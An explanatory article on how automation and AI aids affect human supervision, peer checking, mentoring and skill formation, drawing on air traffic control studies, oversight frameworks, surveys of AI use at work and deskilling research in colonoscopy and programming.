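# Human supervision of AI-assisted decisions: can oversight and peer checking survive automation?

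## What do supervisors and colleagues do when they check work?

Human supervision of AI-assisted decisions means one person checking work that another has done with the help of an AI system. For example, a senior doctor countersigns a diagnosis that a junior reached with image-analysis software, or a programmer reviews code that a colleague wrote partly with a language model. Such checks are much older than AI, and they rest on the usually unstated assumption that the checker can learn something about a person from their work. Automation weakens that assumption. In 1982, V. David Hopkin was already analysing how automation affects supervision in air traffic control.

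Most research and law on "human oversight" concerns the simpler case of a person overseeing a machine. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Supervisors and colleagues oversee the machine less directly, by checking the work of the person who uses it.

### Worker, aid and checker

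Checking AI-assisted work involves a worker, an AI aid and a checker. The worker makes the decision or writes the draft, and is responsible for the result. The AI aid is the system the worker uses. The checker is the supervisor, colleague or reviewer who judges the worker's work.

A framework with a similar structure grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The framework, described in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), separates a "task layer", which contains the AI system and the people who work with it, from an "oversight layer" above it. In the paper's example, software highlights possible acute bleeding on a head scan and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and a radiologist or emergency clinician reads the images and decides. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, while a clinical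 safety officer watches for drift, or changes in the AI system's performance over time.

Suppose a junior doctor on a night shift reads such a scan. The software marks nothing and gives a low probability, she writes "no acute bleed", and a senior doctor must countersign her report before the patient goes home. He may not learn whether she studied the images before she looked at the score, whether she let the score settle a doubt, or whether she used the software at all. Her report can be worded the same whether she read the images carefully or only glanced at the score. He has to judge how a colleague used a machine that he may never see, whereas someone overseeing the machine itself has to judge whether its output is right and whether to override it.

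The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), an issue of its TechDispatch series, it argues that a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts a system's output mainly because the system produced it. The same reasoning extends to a senior who checks that person's work, since he may be supervising a machine while believing that he is supervising a colleague.

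Gaube and colleagues allow for the junior to oversee the software herself, since their layers describe roles and one person can fill two of them. But Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point to conflicts between the roles. For example, a personnel manager who must invite only the strongest candidates may find that this conflicts with a duty to guard against unfairness in the software that ranks them. A separate checker avoids this conflict but is further from the work.

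### What the checking is for

Catching errors is the function people usually have in mind. A bookkeeper's colleague, for example, spots a misplaced decimal point before the invoice goes out. Stepping in goes further, because the checker takes over the task, as a driving instructor does when he brakes for the pupil. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between the two. The distinction matters because a person can find an error in a finished document hours later, but whoever takes over a running task needs to know what is happening at that moment.

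Other functions concern the worker more than the work. Supervisors judge competence, as when a ward sister who has watched a new nurse prepare medicines for a month decides that he can do nights alone. They also pass on standards. An editor who sends back a marked-up article teaches the reporter what the newspaper will and will not print. Colleagues share load. A cashier knows when to open a second till because she can see her neighbour's queue growing. Somebody also answers for the result. The chief engineer who signs the drawings for a footbridge will have to explain them if it cracks.

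One countersignature can serve several of these functions. The senior who reads the junior's report may find a missed bleed, revise his opinion of her, explain what she overlooked and take on responsibility for the patient. If she used an AI aid, he can still catch the error by reading the scan correctly, but to judge her he also has to know what she contributed. He can learn little from fifty correct reports about how she would do when the software is down. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes periodic tests of how people decide without the system's support. Teaching also depends on knowing what the junior did. If she misread a shadow, the senior can show her why, but if she never looked because the software had marked nothing, explaining the shadow would not address her failure to look.

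### Four ways of checking

A checker can watch the work, review its record, inspect the product or redo the task. Oversight can happen while a system runs or afterwards, and it can cover every output or only a sample, as the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report of a Dagstuhl seminar.

Watching the work requires the most access. The senior has to be there, or see the junior's screen, while she reads the scan, which takes as much of his time as hers. He can see whether she looked at the images or the score first, how long she lingered, and where she hesitated. He also needs the skill to make sense of what he sees. Gaube and colleagues identify three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cues must be available, the overseer must notice them, and he must interpret them correctly. Sitting next to the junior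 makes the cues available, but it doesn't guarantee that the senior will notice them or interpret them correctly.

A record lets the checker review work later and choose what to look at. It can consist of notes, logs, time stamps or earlier drafts, but somebody must have arranged in advance to keep them. Reviewing a record takes less time than watching, especially with sampling; the EDPS gives a tenth of all logs as an example of a fixed rate. It also takes a different skill, because the checker has to reconstruct the reasoning from traces. These may be scattered across systems, with one showing when the junior opened the images and another when the software displayed its score. The EDPS also objects that sampling happens after the decision has taken effect, when a patient may already have been harmed, and that it does nothing for people whose cases fall outside the sample.

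Inspecting the product is the quickest check. The senior reads the report and signs it, in perhaps a minute, without access to anything else. The check then depends entirely on his skill at spotting errors from the report alone, and some errors can't be seen there. "No acute bleed" reads the same whether or not there is blood on the scan. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which the EDPS quotes, that a person who cannot follow a computer's steps in real time can judge only whether its decisions are "acceptable". A senior who sees only the report is similarly limited in judging the combined work of the junior and the software.

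Redoing the task has the opposite requirements. The senior opens the scan and reads it himself. He needs the original material, at least the junior's level of skill and about as much time as she took, but no access to her or to the software. If he forms his view before he reads hers, he also avoids being swayed by her answer. Sterz and colleagues describe how a high computed risk score can sway judges in this way, by making them notice the evidence that agrees with it. The EDPS makes the same distinction between two versions of the "four-eyes principle", the rule that a second person must confirm a critical decision. The second person reviews the first one's answer in the sequential version, while in the parallel version both judge without knowledge of each other.

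People who check work rarely redo it, because they lack the time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran four workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, in which specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many participants still tried to go through every test, and they found this ineffective and frustrating. The study is qualitative and the deadline was artificial, so it offers no estimate of how many errors such checking finds. It does suggest that conscientious people who haven't been told how to check start redoing the work and run out of time.

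A countersignature can rest on any of the four, and it looks the same in each case.

### Four ways in which checks weaken

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of looking for evidence oneself. Sterz and colleagues use a definition from the psychological literature, in which the machine's output serves as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A junior who stops scrolling through a scan because the software has marked nothing shows the bias as clearly as one who accepts a false alarm.

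Complacency means paying less attention after a system has worked well for a long time. Sterz and colleagues call it "learned carelessness", and they concede that it is partly rational, because when a system almost never fails, attention does more good elsewhere. Each month in which the system misses no bleeds gives the junior a better reason to look less closely, but that reason no longer holds when the system does miss one.

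Social loafing means putting in less effort because someone else shares the task, and it can happen without automation. For example, a junior reads a scan quickly because a senior will look at the report, and the senior signs the report quickly because the junior has read the scan. Gaube and colleagues identified a related risk when they applied their framework to a hiring process, where responsibility could become diffused between two people the organisation had named as overseers. This was a planning exercise, and they did not measure how much effort either person would make.

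Correlated errors are errors that two checkers tend to make on the same cases. The more their errors overlap, the less the second check adds. This can happen even when both people try their hardest. The junior and the senior may miss the same faint bleed because the image is poor, they trained in the same department, or both looked at the same software output before the scan.

### When is a checker in a position to check?

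Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight and ask what a person needs to achieve it. They identify four conditions, which the Dagstuhl seminar adopted in 2025 and Langer and colleagues list in their summary of the seminar.

- Epistemic access: the overseer has sufficient knowledge of the situation in which he decides, including the risks and what he could do about them.
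- Causal power: he can make a real difference. A stop button with no wire behind it is a "pseudo-option".
- Self-control: he can settle on a course of action and carry it through. Lack of sleep removes this ability, and so does a job so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.
- Fitting intentions: he wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake.

All four are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the task. On this account, the first three together make up moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions.

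The EDPS credits its list to Sterz and colleagues but replaces self-control with agency. Its list consists of means to intervene, access to the relevant information, agency and fitting intentions. Agency means that operators can override the system when appropriate. The EDPS explains that, for this, they must not have to fear consequences from their employer. Its example is an algorithm that sorted Poland's job seekers into three categories of support between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had formal authority to change the result, but they had too many clients and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Even an alert adviser could lack agency under these conditions. A senior doctor may have the authority to override a system but be too tired at five in the morning to use it. A checker needs both self-control and agency, so the two lists are more useful together.

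Both lists concern a person who oversees a system, and they only partly fit the senior who countersigns. He has considerable causal power over the case, since he can refuse to sign, order another scan or keep the patient in, but he has much less over the software. He can report a fault to the people who maintain it, but only if he knows that the software played a part. A colleague of equal rank can often only comment.

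Self-control and agency depend largely on how the hospital organises the work. The EDPS checklist proposes a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during oversight, but a senior who signs reports between his own patients has neither safeguard. Intentions also depend on management. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated demands for the repayment of welfare benefits between 2016 and 2019, many employees passed on the notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

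Epistemic access is the condition that a second-line checker is most likely to lack, and the one that goodwill and spare time do least to provide. If a hospital gives the senior an extra hour, he can read the scan again, but he still will not know what the junior saw for herself and what she took from the software. Sterz and colleagues require only sufficient knowledge, so this gap matters more for some functions than for others. He may still find the bleed, but it is harder for him to judge her competence or correct her method.

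It also affects what the senior's signature means. If moral responsibility requires epistemic access, a senior who could not have known how the diagnosis was reached is not fully responsible for that part of it, even if he signed it. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. The law may still hold him to his signature. Sterz and colleagues caution against reading their account of moral responsibility as a legal one.

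## How does automation hide work from supervisors and colleagues?

A supervisor can lose sight of how someone reached a decision even if nobody conceals anything. Hopkin explained why in a 1982 analysis of supervisors in charge of teams of air traffic controllers, the people who keep aircraft a safe distance apart. The supervisor is often the most mobile member of the team, and he talks to the others directly as well as over formal communication links. Whether he can supervise them depends on practical matters such as how the team divides its work, who has which equipment, what information he can readily use and where he is in the room.

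### Hopkin's argument

Hopkin noted that automated aids often help an individual controller rather than the team, so a supervisor may have no direct access to some of the aids his controllers use. The supervisor then can't directly supervise how they use those aids, and has to judge whether a controller acted appropriately from what the controller does and says and what the controller's display shows.

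Automation also makes each controller's tasks more self-contained, with more passive monitoring and less active participation. This makes the work harder to supervise, because someone who is watching a screen attentively can look much like someone who is merely facing it. Hopkin concluded that if a supervisor cannot directly know all the information a controller is using, he has far less reason to step in, and "the feasibility of supervision becomes dubious". In highly automated systems, traditional supervision may become impossible.

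Suppose a computer proposes a climb to keep two aircraft apart, and the controller passes the instruction to the pilot. The supervisor hears only the instruction, so he can't tell whether the controller assessed the traffic herself or read out the computer's answer. If the instruction seems odd, he has good reason to keep quiet, because she may know something he doesn't. Hopkin noted that a supervisor's extra responsibilities must be based on something, such as greater knowledge, access to additional facilities or formal authority. If only the controller can see the computer's proposals, the supervisor keeps his authority but has a weaker claim to greater knowledge.

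Supervisors have always had to infer what a controller was thinking from what she did, so Hopkin's conclusion is a matter of degree. How much a supervisor loses depends on how much of the work used to be visible and how much of that the new equipment removes.

Hopkin argued that supervision could still work, but that it takes careful planning and not just a job title. Designers can treat the supervisor as part of the team from the start and give him equipment designed on the same principle as everyone else's. If they want him to relieve an overloaded controller, they have to plan for this when they lay out the workspace, so that he can take over some of her tasks without duplicating her work or distracting her. They must also divide responsibilities clearly, so that neither person omits a vital action in the belief that the other is doing it.

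Some plans of the time removed the supervisor altogether and left controllers to supervise equipment instead of people. Hopkin accepted this option on the condition that designers reassign every essential function the supervisor had performed, and give each position the information and equipment it needs. Designers must first know what all those functions are. A job description may state that the supervisor allocates staff, but leave out that he notices when a controller is having a bad night.

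### What controllers could see of each other

Air traffic controllers learned much of what they knew about each other's work from paper flight strips. Each strip shows the flight plan of one aircraft, and controllers arrange the strips on a board next to the radar screen. Mackay's *Is Paper Safer?* reports on a four-month study of a team near Paris that guided aircraft between airports. The detailed notes covered over 100 hours of work, almost 50 of them on video.

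When a pilot and a controller agreed on a new altitude, the controller wrote it on the strip and underlined it. If two aircraft might conflict, she put their strips next to each other. A colleague who glanced at the board could see which problems she had noticed and what she had decided. When two controllers wrote on different strips at the same time, each was aware of the other's note and checked it at the next opportunity. Students touched the strips in a conflict one by one, which Mackay described as thinking out loud with their hands.

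The team had no official supervisor, and its senior members took turns running the room. Colleagues therefore did most of the checking, often while doing something else. A planning controller, who organised incoming traffic, spoke on the phone partly so that the radar controller next to her could overhear. She kept new strips out of his sight if they could wait and placed urgent ones right in front of him. Team members who seemed to be off duty sat chatting nearby, but would break off mid-sentence to pick up a phone.

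Controllers in Paris also learned about the person doing the work. They could tell when a colleague was tired, was less efficient than usual or had become "scared", and someone returning from an illness worked in the supporting role until he was back in shape. This let them judge each other's competence without needing a formal appraisal.

Other workplaces resembled air traffic control in this respect. Christian Heath and Paul Luff studied control rooms on the London Underground, where one person manages the trains on a line and another makes announcements to passengers. AcaWiki's *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, a summary of their study, explains that the two overhear each other's calls, infer what is happening and make their own calls accordingly, rarely needing to discuss it. Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation teams, used the term "horizon of observation" for what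 lets team members see each other's work and step in. Seeing the work is of limited use to someone who doesn't know how to do it. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of his account, adds that people in these teams often work their way through several positions, so they understand the jobs they are watching.

Edwards and Kirwan asked controllers more directly what they look for in each other. For *Working on the edge of performance*, Edwards and Kirwan drew on interviews with 23 controllers at Maastricht, a centre for high-altitude traffic. The article appeared in the winter 2014 issue of HindSight, a magazine on air traffic safety. The controllers described signs that a colleague was close to the limit of what he could handle:

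| State of the colleague | Signs that others can observe |
|---|---|
| High workload | Speaks louder and faster, misses actions, doesn't hear the person next to him, overlooks simple solutions |
| Low workload | Sits back, talks to colleagues, forgets an aircraft |
| Fatigue | Speaks more slowly, mixes up call signs, makes several small mistakes |
| Loss of the overall picture | Falls silent, looks back and forth, doesn't know which pilot is calling |

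All 23 described using these signs, and some found them easier to notice in other people than in themselves. They also acted on the signs. For example, a coordinating controller who saw that his colleague was tired would double-check the colleague's instructions to pilots and try to solve problems before they reached the colleague.

These studies are good evidence that people monitor each other in these ways, but none of them measures how many errors the monitoring catches. People can also misread the signs. In Maastricht, talking to colleagues was a sign that a controller had too little to do and might miss something, but Mackay found that the controllers who chatted in Paris were following the traffic closely. The strips were not always up to date either. A few senior controllers wrote very little on theirs, then filled them in quickly just before the next team arrived.

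### What later automation kept and lost

*Flight to the Future* (1997), a US National Research Council panel's report on automation in air traffic control, suggests that the earliest systems may have unintentionally reduced teamwork. Before radar displays automatically showed each aircraft's identity and position, controllers had to tell each other. Once everyone could read the information on a screen, they may have overlooked the benefits of talking.

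The panel's second report, the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), describes how controllers asked their coordinators for help less often once computers began to transfer responsibility for an aircraft automatically from one controller to the next. The coordinators could still see what the controllers were doing, but they had lost an everyday reason to look and tended to pay less attention. The panel gave no figures for this effect, but it fits Hopkin's prediction that self-contained tasks are harder to supervise.

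The same report uses the word "witnessability" to describe how paper strips let another controller see what someone was doing and what remained to be done. When Mackay visited the Maastricht control room, her host said that controllers had moved from paper to electronic strips. Over two days, she saw them ignore the electronic strips completely, apart from one student taking his qualification test. The strips arranged themselves automatically, which the controllers said made them useless. Every controller kept a pad of handwritten notes instead.

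Some of the information had therefore moved from a shared board, where everyone knew the notation, to personal notes that colleagues would find harder to interpret. The host, who was not a controller, did not know this. At the Amsterdam approach centre, another host said that controllers no longer wrote on strips, then handed over about 50 used ones, 80% of which had writing on them. Two anecdotes can't show how often this happens, but they do show that managers can be wrong to assume that people use a system as its designers intended.

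A near-collision described in the panel's 1997 report shows how automation can leave a supervisor unaware of the instructions a crew is following. Many airliners carry a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. In this case, a controller cleared a Boeing 737 to climb without noticing a light aircraft in its way. He then told the crew to keep the other aircraft in sight. Immediately afterwards, the cockpit system told them to descend, and they obeyed, as their company required. The light aircraft passed about 200 feet above them. The controller could not see the system's commands, so the descent surprised him. The system may well have prevented a disaster after his mistake, but he was responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, and for some moments he did not know what one of them was going to do or why.

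Written messages between controllers and pilots also remove the cues carried by speech. One controller told Edwards and Kirwan that he sometimes spoke too fast in heavy traffic, and that he noticed only when a pilot said "Say again". If he sends the instruction over a data link instead, nobody can hear that he is rushing. Edwards and Kirwan expected new warning signs to emerge, but they pointed to a vulnerable period before people have learned them. They also cautioned that the interviews were some years old, and that Maastricht's controllers had since come to see much-improved tools as an asset.

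Automation can also make it harder to judge competence. If controllers routinely accept a computer's solutions, a weak controller's decisions look like a strong one's. The National Research Council panel's 1997 report, drawing on Hopkin's later work, lists this "masking of incompetence" among the possible costs of automation. The panel said that every cost on its list had some empirical support, but that the evidence varied in quality and in relevance to air traffic control.

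Sometimes a staffing decision leaves a controller working alone. Many control positions have one person for radar and radio and another for flight data, but supervisors often combine the two when traffic is light. The panel cites a Canadian sample of 142 irregularities, more than a quarter of which occurred at combined positions. This shows that errors still occur in quiet periods, when a second person seems easiest to spare. It doesn't show that working alone is riskier, because the figure would have to be compared with the share of all work done at combined positions.

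Electronic strips also had benefits. Four studies by a US aviation institute and the University of Oklahoma generally supported the idea that they reduce a controller's workload. The Flight Safety Foundation (1996) also reported that researchers had concluded that the workload saved by not marking strips appeared to outweigh the harm of changing or removing them. However, the four studies examined how individual controllers process information, so they don't show how well a colleague can follow what a controller is doing.

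### The finished draft

Hopkin's supervisor could at least walk over and look, but many managers see only the result. For example, a caseworker in a benefits office may draft a letter refusing a claim, which her manager reads the next morning. The caseworker may have used a language model, a system that generates text in response to written instructions. If so, only she could see the exchange on her screen, and the manager doesn't know what she asked, which answers she rejected or whether she checked the rule that the letter cites.

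This is a more severe form of the problem Hopkin described. As in the control room, the aid serves one person and the manager has no access to it. But the control-room supervisor could still observe the controller's actions, speech and display, while the manager sees only a letter.

People wrote letters in private long before there were language models, but managers can now infer less from the letter itself. A muddled paragraph used to suggest that the caseworker had not understood the rule, and a clear one suggested that she had, because it is hard to explain a rule clearly without understanding it. Fluent writing was also evidence of effort, but with a language model she can now produce it without much effort or understanding.

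A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the manager believes that his caseworkers understand the relevant rule in 60% of cases. Those who understand it write a polished letter 80% of the time, and those who don't manage it 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, a polished letter raises his confidence that the caseworker understood the rule to 86%:

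0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.86

Now suppose that everyone has a language model, and that the two rates rise to 95% and 90%. A polished letter then raises the manager's confidence from 60% to only 61%. He also gets fewer warnings, because only 7% of the letters are rough. Before, 44% were rough, and a rough letter lowered his confidence to 27%. The caseworkers understand the rule as often as before, but the manager has almost no way to tell from the style of their letters which cases need a second look.

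Fluency was never a fair measure of careful work, though. Managers who relied on it overrated people who wrote well about things they hadn't understood, and underrated careful caseworkers writing in a second language. Those caseworkers are better off if managers stop judging them by their prose, but only if managers find another way to recognise their care.

A manager may not know that a worker used an AI aid. In a control room, he could find out which equipment was at each position, but a caseworker can open a language model on her own phone. She may not mention it because the office forbids it, because she thinks of it as a spell-checker, or because nobody asked. If the manager thinks less of work when he learns that AI contributed to it, she has another reason to say nothing, and colleagues who disclose their use are at a disadvantage.

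He could try to guess from the style whether a letter was AI-assisted, but he might accuse someone who wrote every word herself, or miss a generated letter that the caseworker had edited. Even a correct guess would tell him little, because one caseworker may work out the decision and ask the model to improve her wording, while another asks it to decide the claim and changes a few words. Both letters are AI-assisted, but only the first caseworker did the reasoning he is relying on.

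He would learn more by talking to her. He could ask why the claim fails and which new fact would change the decision, and a caseworker who has thought about the case should be able to answer. Her spoken answers would restore part of the evidence that Hopkin's supervisor had. But a manager who signs dozens of letters a day has time to ask about only some of them.

### When digital work is easier to see

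Digital work can also be more visible than work on paper. Only people near the board could read a flight strip, and strips sometimes went astray. Mackay heard about a student who pocketed one while busy and then couldn't find it, and about a controller who dropped one that a colleague threw to him. A shared document lets a manager in another city follow a draft as it develops. The version history can show him whether the caseworker revised the text over an afternoon or pasted it in all at once. If the office's language model keeps a record of her questions, he may be able to read those too, although they won't reveal everything she considered.

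A National Research Council panel argued in 1998 that automation in air traffic control could greatly help people working in different places cooperate by giving them a shared picture of the situation. The panel recommended sharing live information graphically among everyone affected.

A European simulation from around 1991, described by the panel, shows how much depends on the design of the displays. It compared pairs of controllers who sat side by side with pairs who sat apart and communicated only through their displays and a communications link. At first, the electronic strips showed a lot of permanent information, but not which tasks were still outstanding. The planning controller also had no live radar picture and had to keep consulting his colleague's display. In a second version, the designers gave him his own radar picture and cut the tables to a minimum. Hopkin had recommended a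 similar approach for supervisors, which was to decide what the second person needs to see and put it at his position.

Access alone may not be enough, however, because the overseer still has to notice the cues, as Gaube and colleagues point out. In the Paris control room, a radar controller overheard his colleague's phone calls and saw a strip that she placed in front of him, without looking for either. A manager has to decide to open a version history, and has little reason to when the letter reads well. Software could flag certain drafts for him, such as those that cite a rule the caseworker never opened, but someone has to think of this in advance.

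Visibility can also change how people work. Controllers in Paris could see each other equally well, but a manager who reads a caseworker's questions to a language model doesn't usually show her his own. If she expects him to read her clumsy questions, she may ask them on her phone instead, and the shared document will then contain only the text she pastes into it.

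## Do people who work with AI still help and train one another?

Hopkin expected automation to affect help between colleagues much as it affects supervision. He discussed the assistants who supported air traffic controllers, for example by gathering information over the telephone. Assistants originally prepared flight strips and delivered them by hand. Machines then took over the preparation, and by 1982 many controllers had electronic displays that gave them the same information without an assistant.

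### Why people stop handing over work

Controllers also began to keep tasks they could still have handed over. Hopkin's main explanation was that doing a task often took a controller no longer than explaining it to someone else. Entering data into a new device might be a burden at first, but with practice a controller could do it as easily as he talked while watching the radar. Delegating also gave him extra work, because he had to fit the assistant's result into his own understanding of the traffic.

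A language model can have the same effect in an office. Suppose a lawyer takes 30 minutes to summarise a contract. She could spend 10 minutes explaining the job to a trainee, then 5 minutes checking each summary. The trainee saves her 25 minutes per contract, so she recovers the time she spent explaining on the first one. With an AI aid, she can produce and check a summary herself in 6 minutes. The trainee now saves her only 1 minute per contract, so she needs ten contracts to recover that time. If the aid cuts her own time to 5 minutes, she never recovers it because the trainee no longer saves her any time.

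These invented numbers include only the lawyer's own time. What the trainee learns may benefit the firm years later, but it doesn't help the lawyer meet her deadline. Her choice is reasonable each time, but it always deprives the trainee of a chance to practise.

Hopkin was also concerned about how assistants would see themselves. Air traffic controllers develop their professional standards largely as members of a team, and an assistant who considers his own job peripheral may find it harder to commit to those standards. Hopkin therefore wanted assistants to have tasks they could manage with their more limited training but that still let them develop their skills. He didn't think controllers should delegate everything they could, because a controller who hands over too much may understand less of what is happening. This was an argument about how to design jobs, and it doesn't show how much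 help people actually stop giving.

### Do people ask their colleagues fewer questions?

AI aids can directly replace one form of help between colleagues, which is answering questions. A junior programmer who doesn't understand an error message can ask a language model instead of a colleague. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). Many questions that employees once asked colleagues now went to Claude first. Some people reported fewer opportunities for mentoring, but about half said the way their team worked together hadn't changed.

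One employee estimated that 80 to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. The same person was also asking far more questions than before, so the number that went to colleagues may have fallen by less than that. For example, someone who used to ask colleagues 10 questions a week might now ask 50 in total and take 85% of them to Claude, which would still leave seven or eight for colleagues.

A senior engineer at the company was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. A question helps the person who asks it, and the person who answers learns what a colleague doesn't yet understand. If a junior programmer asks Claude why her code keeps failing, she may get an excellent explanation, but her supervisor doesn't find out that she needed one.

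All this evidence is self-reported. The staff answered under their own names, worked for the company that sells Claude, and chose whether to take part. Anthropic also analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool, and found that the average number of messages a person sent Claude per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1 between February and August 2025. This measures how people work with Claude. To find out whether they help each other less, a researcher would have to count something else, such as the questions in a team's chat channels before and after the tool arrived.

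Mentors outside the company describe a different problem, in which learners still talk to them but reveal less. In *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied Google Summer of Code, a programme that pays newcomers to work on open-source software under a mentor. They screened the mentors' private mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and organisers in June and July 2026. One had accepted an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then discovered the person couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another had found reviewing easier when he understood what a mentee was thinking, and now felt he had to be more guarded. When a third asked contributors why they had made a change, they replied with an AI-generated answer.

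Mentors spent more time checking work and enforcing rules about AI, which left less time for teaching. One organisation withdrew from the programme because it could no longer cope. This could affect later generations too, because the programme depends on past participants returning as mentors to replace people who leave.

Some mentors found AI helpful. One used it to prepare introductory material and could debug problems and answer mentees' questions quickly, and another thought it helped people ask more nuanced questions. Xing and colleagues chose interviewees with different roles and opinions of AI, so their study shows a range of experiences but not how common each is. They also interviewed no mentees, and a mentor may think a silent mentee has stopped thinking when the mentee has found the answer elsewhere.

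### Will tomorrow's checkers know how to check?

A senior doctor can spot a missed bleed on a head scan because he has read many scans himself. If juniors now get less practice, hospitals may eventually promote people who lack this skill. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review in the New England Journal of Medicine, distinguishes "deskilling", the loss of a skill, from "never-skilling", the failure to develop it. It also describes "mis-skilling", in which errors or biases in the AI system reinforce bad habits.

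Hopkin had noticed a similar difficulty among maintenance technicians. The better they became at preventing faults, the less practice they got at diagnosing them, and the faults that still occurred were puzzling because they were rare. A person who checks AI-assisted work may face the same difficulty, since the remaining errors can be the unusual ones.

The clearest evidence on learning comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment in which 52 programmers worked with an unfamiliar code library, some with AI assistance and some without. They then took a quiz on the concepts they had just used. Those with AI averaged 50% and those without averaged 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The AI group was not significantly faster at the coding.

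The difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score that people achieved without AI, though several news reports gave it as 17%. Shen and Tamkin found that AI use impaired people's understanding of the concepts and their ability to read code and find errors in it. These skills are also important for checking code, and a reviewer who lacks them can contribute little beyond running the tests.

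How people used the AI appeared to matter a great deal. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026), participants who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, because access to AI was assigned at random but participants chose how to use it. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable from the start. The quiz also came soon after the task, so it didn't measure what people would know after using the library at work for a year.

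A later experiment with logic puzzles, reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), found a similar pattern. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with the option of asking AI for help, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. Here too, people who were already struggling may have been more likely to ask.

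But AI can also help people learn. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), an article on human and machine thinking, describes a trial in which students with a well-designed AI tutor learned more, and in less time, than students in an active-learning class. The tutor's designers made sure that students did the reasoning steps themselves. This is compatible with the result for programmers, since in both cases learning seems to depend on whether the learner or the machine does the part of the work that teaches the skill.

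People who produce the same AI-assisted output can therefore be learning at very different rates. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It looked for signs in their practice records that AI was replacing practice. Stronger signs went with slower growth in skill among users with no link to two elite competitions, but not among users with such a link. One explanation is that competitions without AI admit people who use it to practise more and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. The study is observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the slower growth.

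An employer would find it hard to tell these groups apart using its own records. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), data on AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, and give little evidence of whether anyone is learning new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper acknowledges that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale, and this seems right. The experiment with programmers gives good reason to worry about never-skilling, but its participants were learning one library, not becoming reviewers.

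### What happened to experienced doctors?

The best-known evidence of deskilling concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI software to highlight such growths. After that, the software was on or off depending on the date of the examination, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

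The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

A Norwegian trial did not find such a loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Seven of the doctors had performed no more than 1,000 colonoscopies when the trial began. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. The other study used a different measure,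 so the percentages below can't be compared directly.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more while the software was on. When it was removed, their rate did not differ significantly from their starting rate, after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed at any stage.

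One possible reason the studies disagree is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once the software is gone. This would fit Budzyń and colleagues' explanation that people who get used to such support become less motivated and focused when they have to decide without it. Doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience seem more likely to have become less attentive within three months than to have forgotten how to recognize an adenoma.

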